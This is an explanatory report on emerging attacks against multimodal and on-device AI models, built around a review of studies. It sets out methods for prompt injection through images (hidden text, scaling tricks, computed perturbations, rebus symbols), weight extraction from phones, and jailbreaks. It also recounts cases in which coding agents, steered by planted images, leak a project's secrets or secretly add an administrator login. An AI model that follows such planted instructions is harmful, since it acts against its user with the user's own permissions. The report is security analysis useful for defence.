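# Emerging attacks on multimodal and on-device AI models, and how threat catalogues should track them

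## What can an attacker reach in a multimodal or on-device model?

A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of input, usually text and images or sound. Chatbots that answer questions about a photograph are multimodal. Many agents, which are models that can use tools such as a browser or an email account on a user's behalf, are also multimodal because they work from screenshots. An on-device model runs on the user's own phone, car, camera or robot (an edge device) rather than on a server in a data centre. Some models are both, such as one that runs on a phone and describes what the camera sees without a network connection.

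Multimodal and on-device models give an attacker more ways to attack than a text-only chatbot on a guarded server. Someone can hide instructions in a picture, alter the stored numbers that make up the model, or interfere with the camera, the microphone or the chip. The field that studies such attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and much of the vocabulary below follows *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On November 9, 2026, NIST released a draft successor that focuses on agents, with comments open until December 18 (NIST, 2026).

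### From picture to answer

Suppose a user photographs a restaurant menu and asks which dishes contain no nuts. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical model processes such a request. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns the photograph into a sequence of vectors. Each vector is a list of numbers that roughly represents a patch of the picture. A projection module converts these vectors into the language model's format. The system also splits the typed question into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each, and joins the image and text vectors end to end. The language model processes this combined sequence and writes its answer one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step.

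Sound is processed in much the same way, through an audio encoder. If the model is an agent, some of its output tokens form a tool call, such as a command to send an email, and the surrounding software carries it out.

The joined sequence is the weak point because vectors from the menu and the question have the same length and sit side by side, and nothing in them records who wrote the content or whether the model should obey it. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it to SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equally reliable remedy. Developers put special marker tokens around the user's turn and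 around text that a tool returns, and they train models to give the two different weight. But the markers also become vectors, and an attacker can look for inputs that make the model ignore the distinction it learned in training. Even when the model follows its training, an uploaded image is hard to handle because it usually sits inside the user's own turn.

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe another weakness. Developers often reuse encoders that someone else trained on images or sound alone, and the finished model inherits the encoders' vulnerabilities. Evidence that Vassilev and colleagues collected in 2025 indicates that tampering with one kind of input can be enough to mislead the whole model, even when the other inputs are untouched. The usual defence, training on attacked examples, may become too expensive as the number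 of input combinations grows.

### Injection, jailbreak, perturbation

People mix these terms up constantly, partly because one attack can be two of them at once.

*Prompt injection* is content in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. For example, a job applicant adds white text on a white page telling any AI reader to rank the applicant first, and the recruiter's assistant does so. This is indirect prompt injection because the text arrived in material the recruiter asked the model to process.

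A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model break its own safety rules. Usually the user sends it. Someone asks how to get into a neighbour's locked flat, receives a refusal, asks again for the same thing as a scene in a crime novel, and gets the instructions. The recruiter was a victim; here the user is the attacker. (Phone owners use the same word for removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a handset, which is something else.)

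An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an input, computed to make a model misinterpret it while a person notices little or nothing. For example, a seller could add faint noise to a photo of a banned knife so that a marketplace's filter classifies it as a spoon.

So a perturbation is a tool that can serve either of the other two purposes. Yang and colleagues use one for prompt injection by altering only the image, which makes the model carry out a different task from the one the user typed. The white letters on the CV, by contrast, required no computation.

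Jain and colleagues sort 65 studies by the attacker's goal. Attackers tried to cause wrong answers in 20 studies, get the model to break its safety rules in 21, control its behaviour in 14 and corrupt its training in 11, with one study counted twice. Images or video featured in 58 of the studies and audio in only 9. The survey excluded work that wasn't peer reviewed, so it lags well behind this fast-moving field, but the skew towards images and video is too large for that to explain.

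### The optimization behind most perturbations

Most perturbation attacks solve some version of one problem. Call the input x, the model F and the output the attacker wants t. The attacker looks for a change d:

minimize L(F(x + d), t), with no value in d larger than e in either direction

L is the loss, which is small when the model's output is close to the target. The limit e is the perturbation budget. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer maximizes the loss against the correct one instead. For a jailbreak, the attacker maximizes the probability of forbidden content. Some attacks use a different kind of budget that allows any change to a few pixels and none to the rest, which is a better description of a sticker than of faint noise.

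When the target is text, the loss is found by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each target token and adding the results. For example, if the model gives the tokens of a two-token target probabilities of 1% and 50% with the original picture, the loss is 4.6 + 0.7 = 5.3. If the altered picture raises both probabilities to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.2, and a model that samples tokens by probability will write the target 81% of the time.

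To find d, the attacker runs the picture through the model, measures the loss and works backwards through the network to compute the gradient. For each value in the picture, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and how steeply the loss would fall. The attacker moves each value slightly in that direction, then brings any value that is more than e from its original back within that limit. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, and projected gradient descent takes many. Ordinary training also uses gradients to lower a loss, but it adjusts the weights (the stored numbers that determine what a model computes) instead of the picture.

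Papers usually state the budget as a fraction of 255, because each pixel in an ordinary colour image has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. A grey pixel with all three values at 120 can have each value moved to anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. Yang and colleagues set their basic budget at 16/255, which would allow 104 to 136.

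Such small changes can work because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If moving one value by one level lowers the loss by only 0.000001, moving all of them by eight levels lowers it by about 1.2, as long as the effects roughly add up. A person looking at the picture has no comparable way of adding up 150,000 imperceptible changes.

### How much the attacker has to know

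The method above is a white-box attack because the attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial access. Grey-box attacks matter because companies often combine a public encoder with a private language model, which lets the attacker study the encoder directly.

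A black-box attacker has two main options: query the target many times and infer from its answers which changes help, or build the perturbation on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one, an effect called transfer. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues counted, 36 were black-box, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture.

Yang and colleagues built perturbations on openly available models and tested them on six other models, using three sets of images. On average, 66.36% of the altered images made the target carry out the attacker's task. Rates ranged widely, from as high as 96.08% on BLIP-2, a 2023 model, to between 12.75% and 29.41% on Qwen2.5-VL, the only target released as recently as 2025. The other four targets also date from 2023 and reuse parts of BLIP-2, so some of this transfer is between closely related models. The reported result for each target also comes from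 whichever source model worked best, and an attacker who cannot test against the target would not know which one to pick. The 66% average is therefore a poor guide to how well the attack would work against a current commercial assistant. The Qwen2.5-VL figures are probably closer.

### What changes when the model moves to a device

Running a model locally has security benefits, because photographs and voice recordings don't have to cross a network and there is no central server to break into. But it also means the developer has handed the model to people it does not control. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* that anyone with physical access to the device, or with privileged software on it, can copy the complete model out of storage.

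Model theft harms every user as well as the developer, because a copied model gives the attacker white-box access. Tsiatsikas and colleagues review REOM, a 2024 tool that converted 92.6% of 244 real phone models back into a form that lets an attacker compute gradients. Attacks using gradients then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for black-box attacks. Those models came from phone apps of that period, and a newer language model on a phone might behave differently, but the gap is large and the mechanism is the same.

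Attackers can often get a model's file easily. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an older finding by Sun and colleagues that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all, and that 66% of the protected ones still allowed extraction. Encryption on disk offers limited protection because the device has to decrypt the weights to use them, and *TZ-LLM* (2025) notes that attackers can then read them from memory. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examined 1,137 model files and related items from across Apple's ecosystem and found readable weights in 368. In a test by the same researchers on a device running iOS 26.1, changing 16 bytes in one weight file flipped the model's prediction on seven of eight test inputs. However, in a 2024 study of more than 200,000 Android apps, which Tsiatsikas and colleagues also review, more sophisticated extraction methods that used memory or side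 effects such as timing worked on the test bench but frequently failed on real apps. The method that worked at scale was opening the app's package and looking inside.

On-device models also take longer to fix. A cloud provider can patch the one service that everyone uses, but a fix for an on-device model has to be installed on every device, which could mean a million phones. Some devices, such as doorbell cameras, may never get the update because their owners don't install it.

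A phone's model shares memory chips with dozens of other apps and relies on the operating system to keep them apart. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for isolating language models on phones, notes that the core of a mobile operating system is large and prone to bugs, and that an attacker who takes it over can steal both the weights and the user's data while the model runs. This is an ordinary computer security concern and hardly controversial, although papers that propose a defence have a motive to emphasise the threat. Rowhammer, which flips bits in one row of memory by rapidly and repeatedly accessing the rows next to it, can even alter data that the attacker's program has no permission to write.

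### Quantized weights

Phones and cameras have little memory, so developers usually shrink the weights before shipping them. Quantization stores each weight as a low-precision number, such as an 8-bit integer, in place of the usual 32-bit one. A model with three billion weights shrinks from 12 gigabytes to 3, or to 1.5 with 4-bit numbers. In a common scheme, a group of weights shares a scale and a zero point, and the device recovers each weight by a short formula:

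value = scale × (integer − zero point)

If the scale is 0.02 and the zero point is 10, the file stores an original weight of 0.517 as 36. Dividing 0.517 by 0.02 gives 25.85, which rounds to 26, and adding the zero point gives 36. When the model runs, the device computes 0.02 × (36 − 10) = 0.52, a rounding error of 0.003. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, so this group can represent only weights between −2.76 and 2.34.

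Each rounding error is harmless alone, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, a quantized model inherits the original's weaknesses and can become even easier to fool as the errors build up through the network. They add that researchers had studied these problems less thoroughly for generative models than for older classifiers. The scales are another exposure, because under the formula, editing one changes every weight that shares it.

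### Three points of access

An attacker can reach the content the model processes, its weights, or the sensors and chips around it. These categories overlap slightly. A sticker on a road sign is a kind of content, but it belongs with the sensors because it has to work through a lens, from several distances and in changing light. Research effort is uneven across the three. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched the on-device literature from 2019 to 2025 and found 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial inputs, but none of the defence papers did.

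| Where the attacker reaches in | Access required | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| The content the model reads: images, sound, documents, web pages | A way to put content in front of the model, or an account to query it. A computed perturbation also needs the weights of this model or a similar one, or many queries | Wrong answers, broken safety rules and, with an agent, tool calls that leak data or act against the user |
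| The stored or running weights | To steal: read access to the file or to memory. To alter: write access to the file, on the device or before it gets there, or code on the same machine that can disturb its memory | A copy of the model, and with it white-box attacks; changed predictions; hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger |
| The sensors and chips | An object or a sound within range of the sensor. For the chip, physical proximity, software on the same device, or inputs that make it work harder | Misread scenes and commands; details of the model leaked through timing or power use; slow responses and a drained battery |

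## How can an image carry instructions to a model?

An attacker can put an instruction into a picture in four ways: by writing it as text, by arranging the pixels so that text appears only after the system shrinks the picture, by adding a computed perturbation, or by spelling out a command in symbols. Each method requires a way to get the picture to the model, such as a web page, an email or an upload. The methods differ in what the attacker has to know, what a person would notice, and how well the attack carries over to other models.

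### Early attacks

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple and gave CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, a photograph of it. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack. CLIP can't follow instructions, so the label could only cause a wrong answer.

In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) tried to use pictures to give instructions to chatbots that accept them. They started with the obvious method, writing the instruction in the picture, but it failed on both of their targets, the small open models LLaVA and PandaGPT. Next they considered altering the picture so that its vectors would match those of the written instruction. That didn't work either, because the parts of the model that handle pictures and text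 come from different systems and produce dissimilar vectors. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses a whole picture into a vector the size of a single token, which leaves little room for a sentence.

The attack that worked used the optimization described in the previous section. Using the model's weights, the researchers adjusted the picture until the most probable reply was a sentence they had chosen. That sentence can affect later replies because a chatbot processes the whole conversation again before each new one. So they made LLaVA open with a promise to follow an instruction, such as talking like a pirate, and it followed the instruction in its later replies. The attack was hardly stealthy, since the user can read that strange first reply. The researchers also put no limit on the size of the perturbation, and they gave examples but no success rates.

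### Text written in the picture

Models have since become much better at reading, so the method that failed in 2023 is now the simplest one. But a model that can read an instruction won't necessarily follow it. In a preliminary test for *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), researchers showed several models a picture of a tiger with text telling them not to describe it. Every model could repeat the text when asked, but only the larger ones, including GPT-4o and a 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, followed it.

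In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how visible text in an image must be for an attack to work. They used photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. On each photograph they wrote an instruction to output a fixed string instead of a description, then sent it to GPT-4-turbo with no other text. The 12 wordings they tried in neon purple letters succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, and those that repeated the demand did especially well. Small letters were far less reliable. With the better wordings, the attack worked 38% of the time at the largest of five small sizes and never at the smallest.

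Nobody would miss neon purple letters. To hide the text, the researchers used software that divides a photograph into regions such as sky, wall or pavement, picked a large and uniform one, and printed the instruction in a colour close to the background. They compared three ways of choosing that colour:

- Each pixel of the text was a slightly brighter version of the pixel beneath it. This blended in best, and it worked at most 10% of the time.
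- Each letter had its own colour, based on the small patch behind it. Success peaked at 19%, or 25% when they spread the text over several regions.
- All of the text had one colour, based on the whole region. This worked 41% of the time, and 64% when the instruction also listed the objects in the photograph and told the model to ignore them.

When the researchers used the region's exact average colour without adding brightness, the last method's success rate fell from 64% to 18%. The model apparently needs strokes of a consistent colour that stand out a little, which also helps people notice them. The 64% is the best result "under stealth constraints", but the researchers didn't ask anyone to look for the text, so it is unknown how well it was hidden from people.

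A bigger limitation is the target, GPT-4-turbo, which dates from 2023. A newer model may read fainter text, which would help the attacker, but it may also have had more training in ignoring instructions inside images.

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested three much newer commercial models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received a scanned document, a genuine question about it, and a tool it was supposed to use only if the user's request required it. The attacker could add one line of text at the top of the document. The attack succeeded only if the model called the attacker's tool with exactly the right arguments.

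Under these conditions, text that described the attacker's task in ordinary language worked on 0% of the documents for Claude, 9% for GPT-5.5 and 18% for Gemini. The researchers then wrote text that supplied the beginning of the reply they wanted, so the model didn't have to choose between the attacker's task and the user's question. That change alone raised the success rate on Claude and Gemini but not on GPT-5.5. After an automated search had tried up to 1,600 versions of this text for each document, success reached 47% on both Claude and GPT-5.5 and 85% on Gemini.

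Those results were for plainly visible text. When the researchers lowered the contrast until the line nearly blended into the page, the success rate dropped to 0% on Claude and GPT-5.5 but only to 77% on Gemini. The test doesn't show whether Claude and GPT-5.5 failed to read the faint line or read it and ignored it. Models of the same generation differ so much that a result from GPT-4-turbo is a weak guide to any of them.

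### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

Software often shrinks a large picture before the model receives it, to save computation or because the encoder accepts only one size. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), which builds on earlier work by Xiao and colleagues, describes how to exploit this step. The attacker slightly alters a picture so that it looks unchanged at full size but becomes a different picture when shrunk.

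The simplest shrinking method, nearest-neighbour scaling, shows how this is possible. To reduce a picture to a quarter of its width and height, it keeps one pixel from every block of four by four and throws away the other 15. Take a light grey picture of 16 by 16 pixels, all with brightness 240. Of its 256 pixels, only 16 will survive. An attacker who knows which ones can turn seven of them black, and the shrunken picture then looks like this:

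```
■ □ □ □
■ □ □ □
■ □ □ □
■ ■ ■ ■
```

The model receives a clear letter L. At full size, the seven black pixels make up under 3% of the picture, and from a normal distance the eye blends each one with the light pixels around it. An altered block has an average brightness of (15 × 240 + 0) / 16 = 225, only slightly darker than 240. Stronger shrinking helps the attacker more, since reducing a picture to an eighth of its width and height keeps only one pixel in 64. Hiding a sentence works the same way but takes a larger picture.

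The attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attack works on the scaling step, whichever model comes after it. But the attacker needs to know how the system scales pictures. If the system averaged every block instead of keeping one pixel, the L in the example would be a faint smudge of 225 on a background of 240.

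Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security company carried out such attacks on real products. Many products use smoother methods than nearest-neighbour scaling. One of these, bicubic interpolation, computes each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some much more weight than others. The researchers changed the heavily weighted pixels in dark parts of a picture, where the changes were hard to see. They sent each product test images of checkerboards, circles and slanted edges and studied the distortions to find out which method it used.

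Their main demonstration was against Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. They connected it to Zapier, a service that lets software operate a user's other online accounts, in a default configuration that approved every tool call without asking. The user uploaded a harmless-looking picture. The shrunken version contained an instruction, and the model followed it by sending data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The command line showed no preview, so the user never saw the shrunken version.

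The researchers made similar attacks work on Gemini's web interface, Gemini's programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, an AI agent product. Vertex AI Studio was particularly misleading because it displayed the full-size picture while the model processed the small one. The demonstrations show that the attack can work from start to finish, but Trail of Bits gave no success rates. The calendar theft also depended on automatic approval, since a confirmation request would have given the user a chance to stop the email. The company suspects that phones and other edge devices are more exposed because they more often force pictures into a fixed size, but it left that for others to test.

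*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) did measure success rates, but for a different kind of hidden text. In this attack, an image generator builds the shapes of letters into a busy texture, such as leaves, woven cloth or reptile scales, which hides them at full size. Shrinking the image averages out the fine detail and leaves the larger pattern of light and dark, making the letters easier to make out. The attack therefore doesn't depend on which individual pixels survive.

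The researchers made 300 such pictures at 512 by 512 pixels and shrank them to 64 by 64. They asked four commercial models to describe both versions and report any text. An attack counted as successful if the model missed the hidden instruction at full size but reported it in the small version. Attacks succeeded 58.75% of the time on average, with similar rates for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus.

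However, a picture of 64 by 64 pixels is tiny, about the size of an icon, and the researchers chose it as a stress test. With less shrinking, the rate fell quickly:

| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

So for a product that shrinks pictures only moderately, 6% is a better estimate than 59% for how often the model reads the instruction. The agents in the same study rarely acted on it.

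*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports much higher numbers, but they are hard to rely on. The study tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 images. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, while the results give 87% to 91%. The paper also reports that a search took about 12 queries and about 23 rounds on average, although each round requires a query.

### Perturbations that replace the user's question

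CrossMPI, the attack by Yang and colleagues described in the first section, alters only the picture but changes which task the model carries out. Many older attacks only made the model misidentify what was in the picture, so a user who asked which animal was in a photograph of a dog would get the answer "sheep". With CrossMPI, a user might ask what colour a bus is, and the model would answer as if asked which animal is in a picture of a sheep.

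The attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the sum of three losses as small as possible:

total loss = answer loss + α × fusion loss + β × noise loss

The *answer loss*, from the first section, is low when the model gives the attacker's answer a high probability. The *fusion loss* uses the model's hidden states, which are the vectors each layer passes to the next. The attacker records the hidden states for their own question and picture, then measures the squared distance between these and the hidden states for the user's question and the altered picture. Reducing this distance makes the model process the user's request as if it were the attacker's. The *noise loss* penalizes fine-grained noise, which is easy to see and tends to depend on quirks of one particular model. The numbers α and β set the weights of the fusion and noise losses. At every step, the attacker averages the total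 loss over the altered picture and five modified copies (rescaled, rotated, brightened or darkened, blurred, and with added noise) so that the perturbation still works after ordinary handling.

The fusion loss uses only a few middle layers, where the researchers believe the model combines the question with the picture. To find these layers, they trained a small classifier on each layer's hidden states to identify the animal in a photograph, then changed the question. In one model, rewording the question made little difference, but asking about a plant instead of an animal lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 25% in layers 13 to 15.

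Targeting the middle layers seems to contribute little to the attack. On one target, using the middle layers gave a success rate of 90.16%, compared with 89.20% for early layers and 87.25% for the final ones. The paper's other main idea, concentrating the perturbation on the important parts of the picture, also added at most a few percentage points on the models tested.

To use CrossMPI, an attacker has to know both the picture and the exact question in advance. Someone who posts an altered photograph online usually can't know what people will ask about it. The attack transfers better between closely related models. It succeeded 99.24% of the time when the attacker had the target model's own weights. On pictures containing text, perturbations built on three older models worked on Qwen2.5-VL 9% to 11% of the time, and those built on its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, worked 21% of the time. The researchers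 didn't attack any closed commercial model.

In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Ding, Xia and colleagues had no access to the weights of the commercial models they attacked, so they built their perturbations on three public CLIP-type encoders. They first chose a sentence for the model to output, such as a recommendation to search for a certain website, and laid it over the picture in very faint letters. They then computed a perturbation that moved the resulting picture's vectors towards both the vector for the sentence as text and the set of vectors for a picture of the sentence in white letters on black.

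They also kept adjusting the picture of the sentence during the attack. Each adjustment moved its vectors closer to those of the text and away from those of the altered photograph, so it remained a useful target for the optimization. Together, the changes to the photograph stayed within 16 of 255 brightness levels.

The researchers then asked four commercial models to describe 100 altered photographs and gave them another 100 with a multiple-choice question. For the questions, they targeted a fixed wrong answer, "None of the above".

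| Model | Target sentence in the description | Wrong answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 2% |

The figures for descriptions are weaker than they look. Another language model scored how similar each output was to the target sentence, and anything above 0.3 counted as a success. For GPT-4o, the average score over all photographs was 0.339. Even if every failure scored zero, the 74% that succeeded averaged only 0.46 (0.339 / 0.74), so many of them must have been loose matches. The researchers nevertheless describe this as a test of the exact sentence. The results for wrong answers are stronger, with an average score of 0.82 for GPT-4o.

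Removing the picture of the sentence as a target cut the attack's success on GPT-4o's descriptions from 74% to 22%. Removing the faint letters instead cut it to 54%, and removing the text target cut it only to 70%. So the attack works mainly by making an encoder respond as if the photograph contained writing. In that respect it is closer to text in a picture than to CrossMPI.

The attack did much worse when Chen and colleagues ran it in their own test on scanned documents. It produced the attacker's tool call in 10% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and never on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Chen and colleagues also built a stronger perturbation attack, using three newer open models and no limit on the size of the changes to the image, but it never worked.

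They suggest that the drop is partly due to the longer target output. A classifier with 1,000 categories has only 1,000 possible outputs, while a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^10, or 10^50, possible outputs of ten tokens. A tool call fails if a single argument is wrong, and small differences between the attacker's model and the target model can easily spoil one token. This explanation is plausible, but the test also used newer models, different pictures and a different user request, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the longer output. The researchers were also presenting a rival attack, so they had less reason to get the best out of this one. Still, nobody in these studies has used a near-invisible perturbation to get exact tool calls reliably from a commercial model.

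### Commands spelled in symbols

The last method uses a row of ordinary pictures as an instruction, without text or noise. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems like the company's own to find weaknesses, demonstrated it in July 2025. One example in NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* consists of a printer, a person waving and a globe. The model interpreted this as "print hello world" and wrote the program. In another, a picture of a cat followed by a document stood for `cat`, the Unix command that displays a file. A bin followed by a document led to a command to delete a file.

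These are rebuses, puzzles in which pictures stand for words. The team contrasts them with the older trick of printing code on a T-shirt in a photograph. A filter can extract the words from the T-shirt and check them for suspicious commands, but it will find no words in a picture of a cat and a document.

NVIDIA attributes the weakness to early fusion, a design used in Meta's Llama 4. An early-fusion model processes picture vectors and text vectors together from its first layer, so a picture of a printer can end up close in meaning to the word "print". But the steps the team lists are very similar to those in the menu example from the first section, where both kinds of vectors also sit side by side in one sequence. The team's other explanation seems more important. Developers train their models to reason about pictures and solve visual puzzles, and a model that is good at this will also solve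 a puzzle that contains an instruction.

The post contains only videos of successful examples, so we don't know how often the attack failed or whether it works when the user has asked about something else. It's also unclear which instructions the method can convey. "Delete file" is easy to draw, but an email address or the exact arguments of a tool call would be much harder.

### Comparing the four

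| Method | What the attacker needs to know | What a person can see | Transfer to other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | Nothing about the weights; many queries to the target help | Plain text, or faint text that works less reliably | Partial: lines tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 worked 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Chen and colleagues |
| Text revealed by shrinking | How the system scales pictures | Odd pixels or textures at full size; the text only if there is a preview | Should work on any model that follows the text, as long as the scaling is similar |
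| Perturbation | The weights of the target or of a similar model; for CrossMPI, also the user's question | Faint noise | Good between related open models, poor for exact outputs from newer commercial ones |
| Symbols | Nothing about the weights | Everything, although the pictures look innocent | Unknown |

It would be tempting to add a column of success rates and sort the table by it. But the studies count different things. Here are the four with measured rates for hidden or barely visible attacks, along with the visible text of Chen and colleagues:

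| Study | What the user asked for | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagaraja and colleagues | Nothing | The model outputs a fixed string | Up to 64% |
| Zhao and colleagues | A description, including any text | The model reports the hidden text, but only after shrinking | 58.75% |
| Yang and colleagues | An answer to a question about the picture | The model answers the attacker's question | 66.36% |
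| Ding and colleagues | A description | The output is similar enough to a target sentence | 7% to 81% |
| Chen and colleagues | An answer to a question about a document | The model makes the exact tool call | 47% to 85% |

These differences can matter more than the choice of method. Plainly visible text succeeded at least 73% of the time when GPT-4-turbo had no other request to handle. When newer commercial models had a real question to answer, text that simply described the attacker's task produced the tool call the attacker wanted at most 18% of the time.

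Studies that compare several methods under the same conditions can still disagree about which works best. Yang and colleagues also tested an attack that writes text into the picture, and it succeeded less than 2% of the time, far less often than their perturbations. Chen and colleagues found the reverse, with visible text working much better than any perturbation. Yang's team attacked mostly older open models and tried to get a short answer, while Chen's team attacked newer models, both open and commercial, and tried to get an exact tool call or a piece of private data. Neither team tested symbols or text that appears when the image is shrunk.

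## What can an image injection do when the model acts for its user?

An image injection can make a chatbot without tools give a wrong answer or a bad link, but it can also make an agent act with its user's permissions. Suppose a woman asks her assistant, which can read and send her email, to file a photographed receipt from a plumber. The plumber has no access to her inbox. But if small print on the receipt tells AI readers to forward her latest bank statement and the model complies, the email is sent from her account under her login, so the mail server would normally accept it. Programmers call such software a confused deputy, because it holds authority that the attacker lacks and uses it on the attacker's behalf.

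The access an attacker can gain depends on what the user has given the agent, and developers give their agents a lot. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes the agents that sort bug reports and review code on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code. These agents often have access to a command line, the project's secrets, or a token that lets them change the project. Anyone with a GitHub account can file a bug report that such an agent will read.

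An attacker can cause a harmful action by making the model misread a fact, without getting it to follow an instruction. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) point out in *Hallucination as Exploit* that every action depends on facts the model has taken from the screen, such as whose account number is on an invoice or whether a page belongs to the user's bank. If a doctored invoice makes the model misidentify the supplier's account, the user's own request to pay the bill sends the money to the wrong place, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands will find none. The same thing can happen without an attacker if the model misreads a genuine invoice.

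### From a picture to a stolen password file

The best-documented case of an image leading to an unauthorized action is Ghostcommit, a proof of concept that the academic ASSET Research Group disclosed on GitHub. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes how an outsider submits a pull request, or proposed change, to a software project. The pull request includes a PNG image and a file called AGENTS.md, where projects keep standing instructions for coding agents. AGENTS.md refers agents to the image, which contains instructions to copy secrets into the project's code in disguised form.

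The attack starts when a developer asks an agent to do unrelated work. The agent loads AGENTS.md, opens the picture, and follows what looks like one of the project's rules. It reads the project's .env file, where developers keep private passwords and keys, and writes the contents into the code as a list of numbers. Computers store letters as numbers (K, E and Y are 75, 69 and 89), so anyone who sees the list can easily turn it back into text. The software company Hyrax (2026) describes one run in which Cursor, a popular coding tool, used Claude Sonnet and wrote out the entire file as 311 numbers on the first try. Standard tools that search code for leaked passwords don't convert lists of numbers back into letters.

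For the theft to succeed, all of the following had to be true:

1. The project accepted the pull request. The researchers helped this along with a fake incident report and a 50-line program that made the rule look genuine.
2. The coding tool loaded AGENTS.md and let the model open the picture.
3. The model treated the text in the picture as a rule it should follow.
4. The agent could read a .env file with real secrets in it.
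5. The developer published the new code without asking why it contained hundreds of unexplained numbers.
6. The attacker could see the published code, as anyone can if the project is public.

Two code review tools failed to catch the attack. According to Hyrax, the automated reviewer CodeRabbit skips PNG files by default, and Cursor's own reviewer, Bugbot, reported no problems. The researchers then tried a picture containing the words "malicious prompt injection" and an explicit instruction to read the .env file, and both reviewers passed that too. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* quotes the researchers as writing, "Nobody looks at images. That's the core of the entire attack." This is a little too strong, because AGENTS.md is plain text, and a careful human reviewer might wonder why a project keeps its coding rules in a picture. The attack also depends on the developer missing the numbers,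 which aren't in an image.

Whether the model obeyed depended heavily on the tool around it. Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets under Cursor and under Google's Antigravity. Under Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, it read the same rule and refused, and Claude Code also refused with every other model the researchers tried. The comparison was between whole products, so it doesn't show which part of Claude Code made the difference. But it does mean that a model's success rate in a laboratory test, like those in the previous section, may be a poor predictor of how a product built on that model behaves. Malwarebytes doesn't report any response from Cursor or Google.

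### InkJect

DeepKeep, an Israeli company, disclosed a similar attack called InkJect at about the same time. The attacker puts a picture containing an instruction in a public code repository and waits for someone to point an agent at the repository. In one test, described in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026), a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website. Without telling the developer, the model also added a members' login system with an administrator account, which gave the attacker full access to the site's back end.

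DeepKeep hid some of the text by writing it in white or near-white on a white background. The text presumably differed slightly from the background, since an exact match would leave nothing in the pixels to read. DeepKeep also skewed or distorted letters, which defeated scanners that extract text from images but not the models. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 all followed both kinds of hidden instruction, according to *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report based on the company's blog post. DeepKeep says these models would have refused the same commands if given as ordinary text.

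That last claim matters most, since without it the picture adds little to an ordinary text injection. Neither report gives the numbers needed to check it. Davison says that success rates varied between the models but not what they were, and that description would fit four models that each obeyed once in fifty attempts as well as four that always obeyed. The faint text that Chen and colleagues tried never worked on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Those models are newer and the task was different, so the results don't contradict each other, but the contrast is a reason to want DeepKeep's figures.

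DeepKeep also has a commercial interest in the finding. In a press release the same month, DeepKeep (2026) promoted its tools for detecting prompt injection, and its chief technology officer concluded from InkJect that AI systems need "purpose-built security". The finding may still be correct, and the mechanism is credible given what else is known about text in images. The company says it informed OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither report includes a reply from them.

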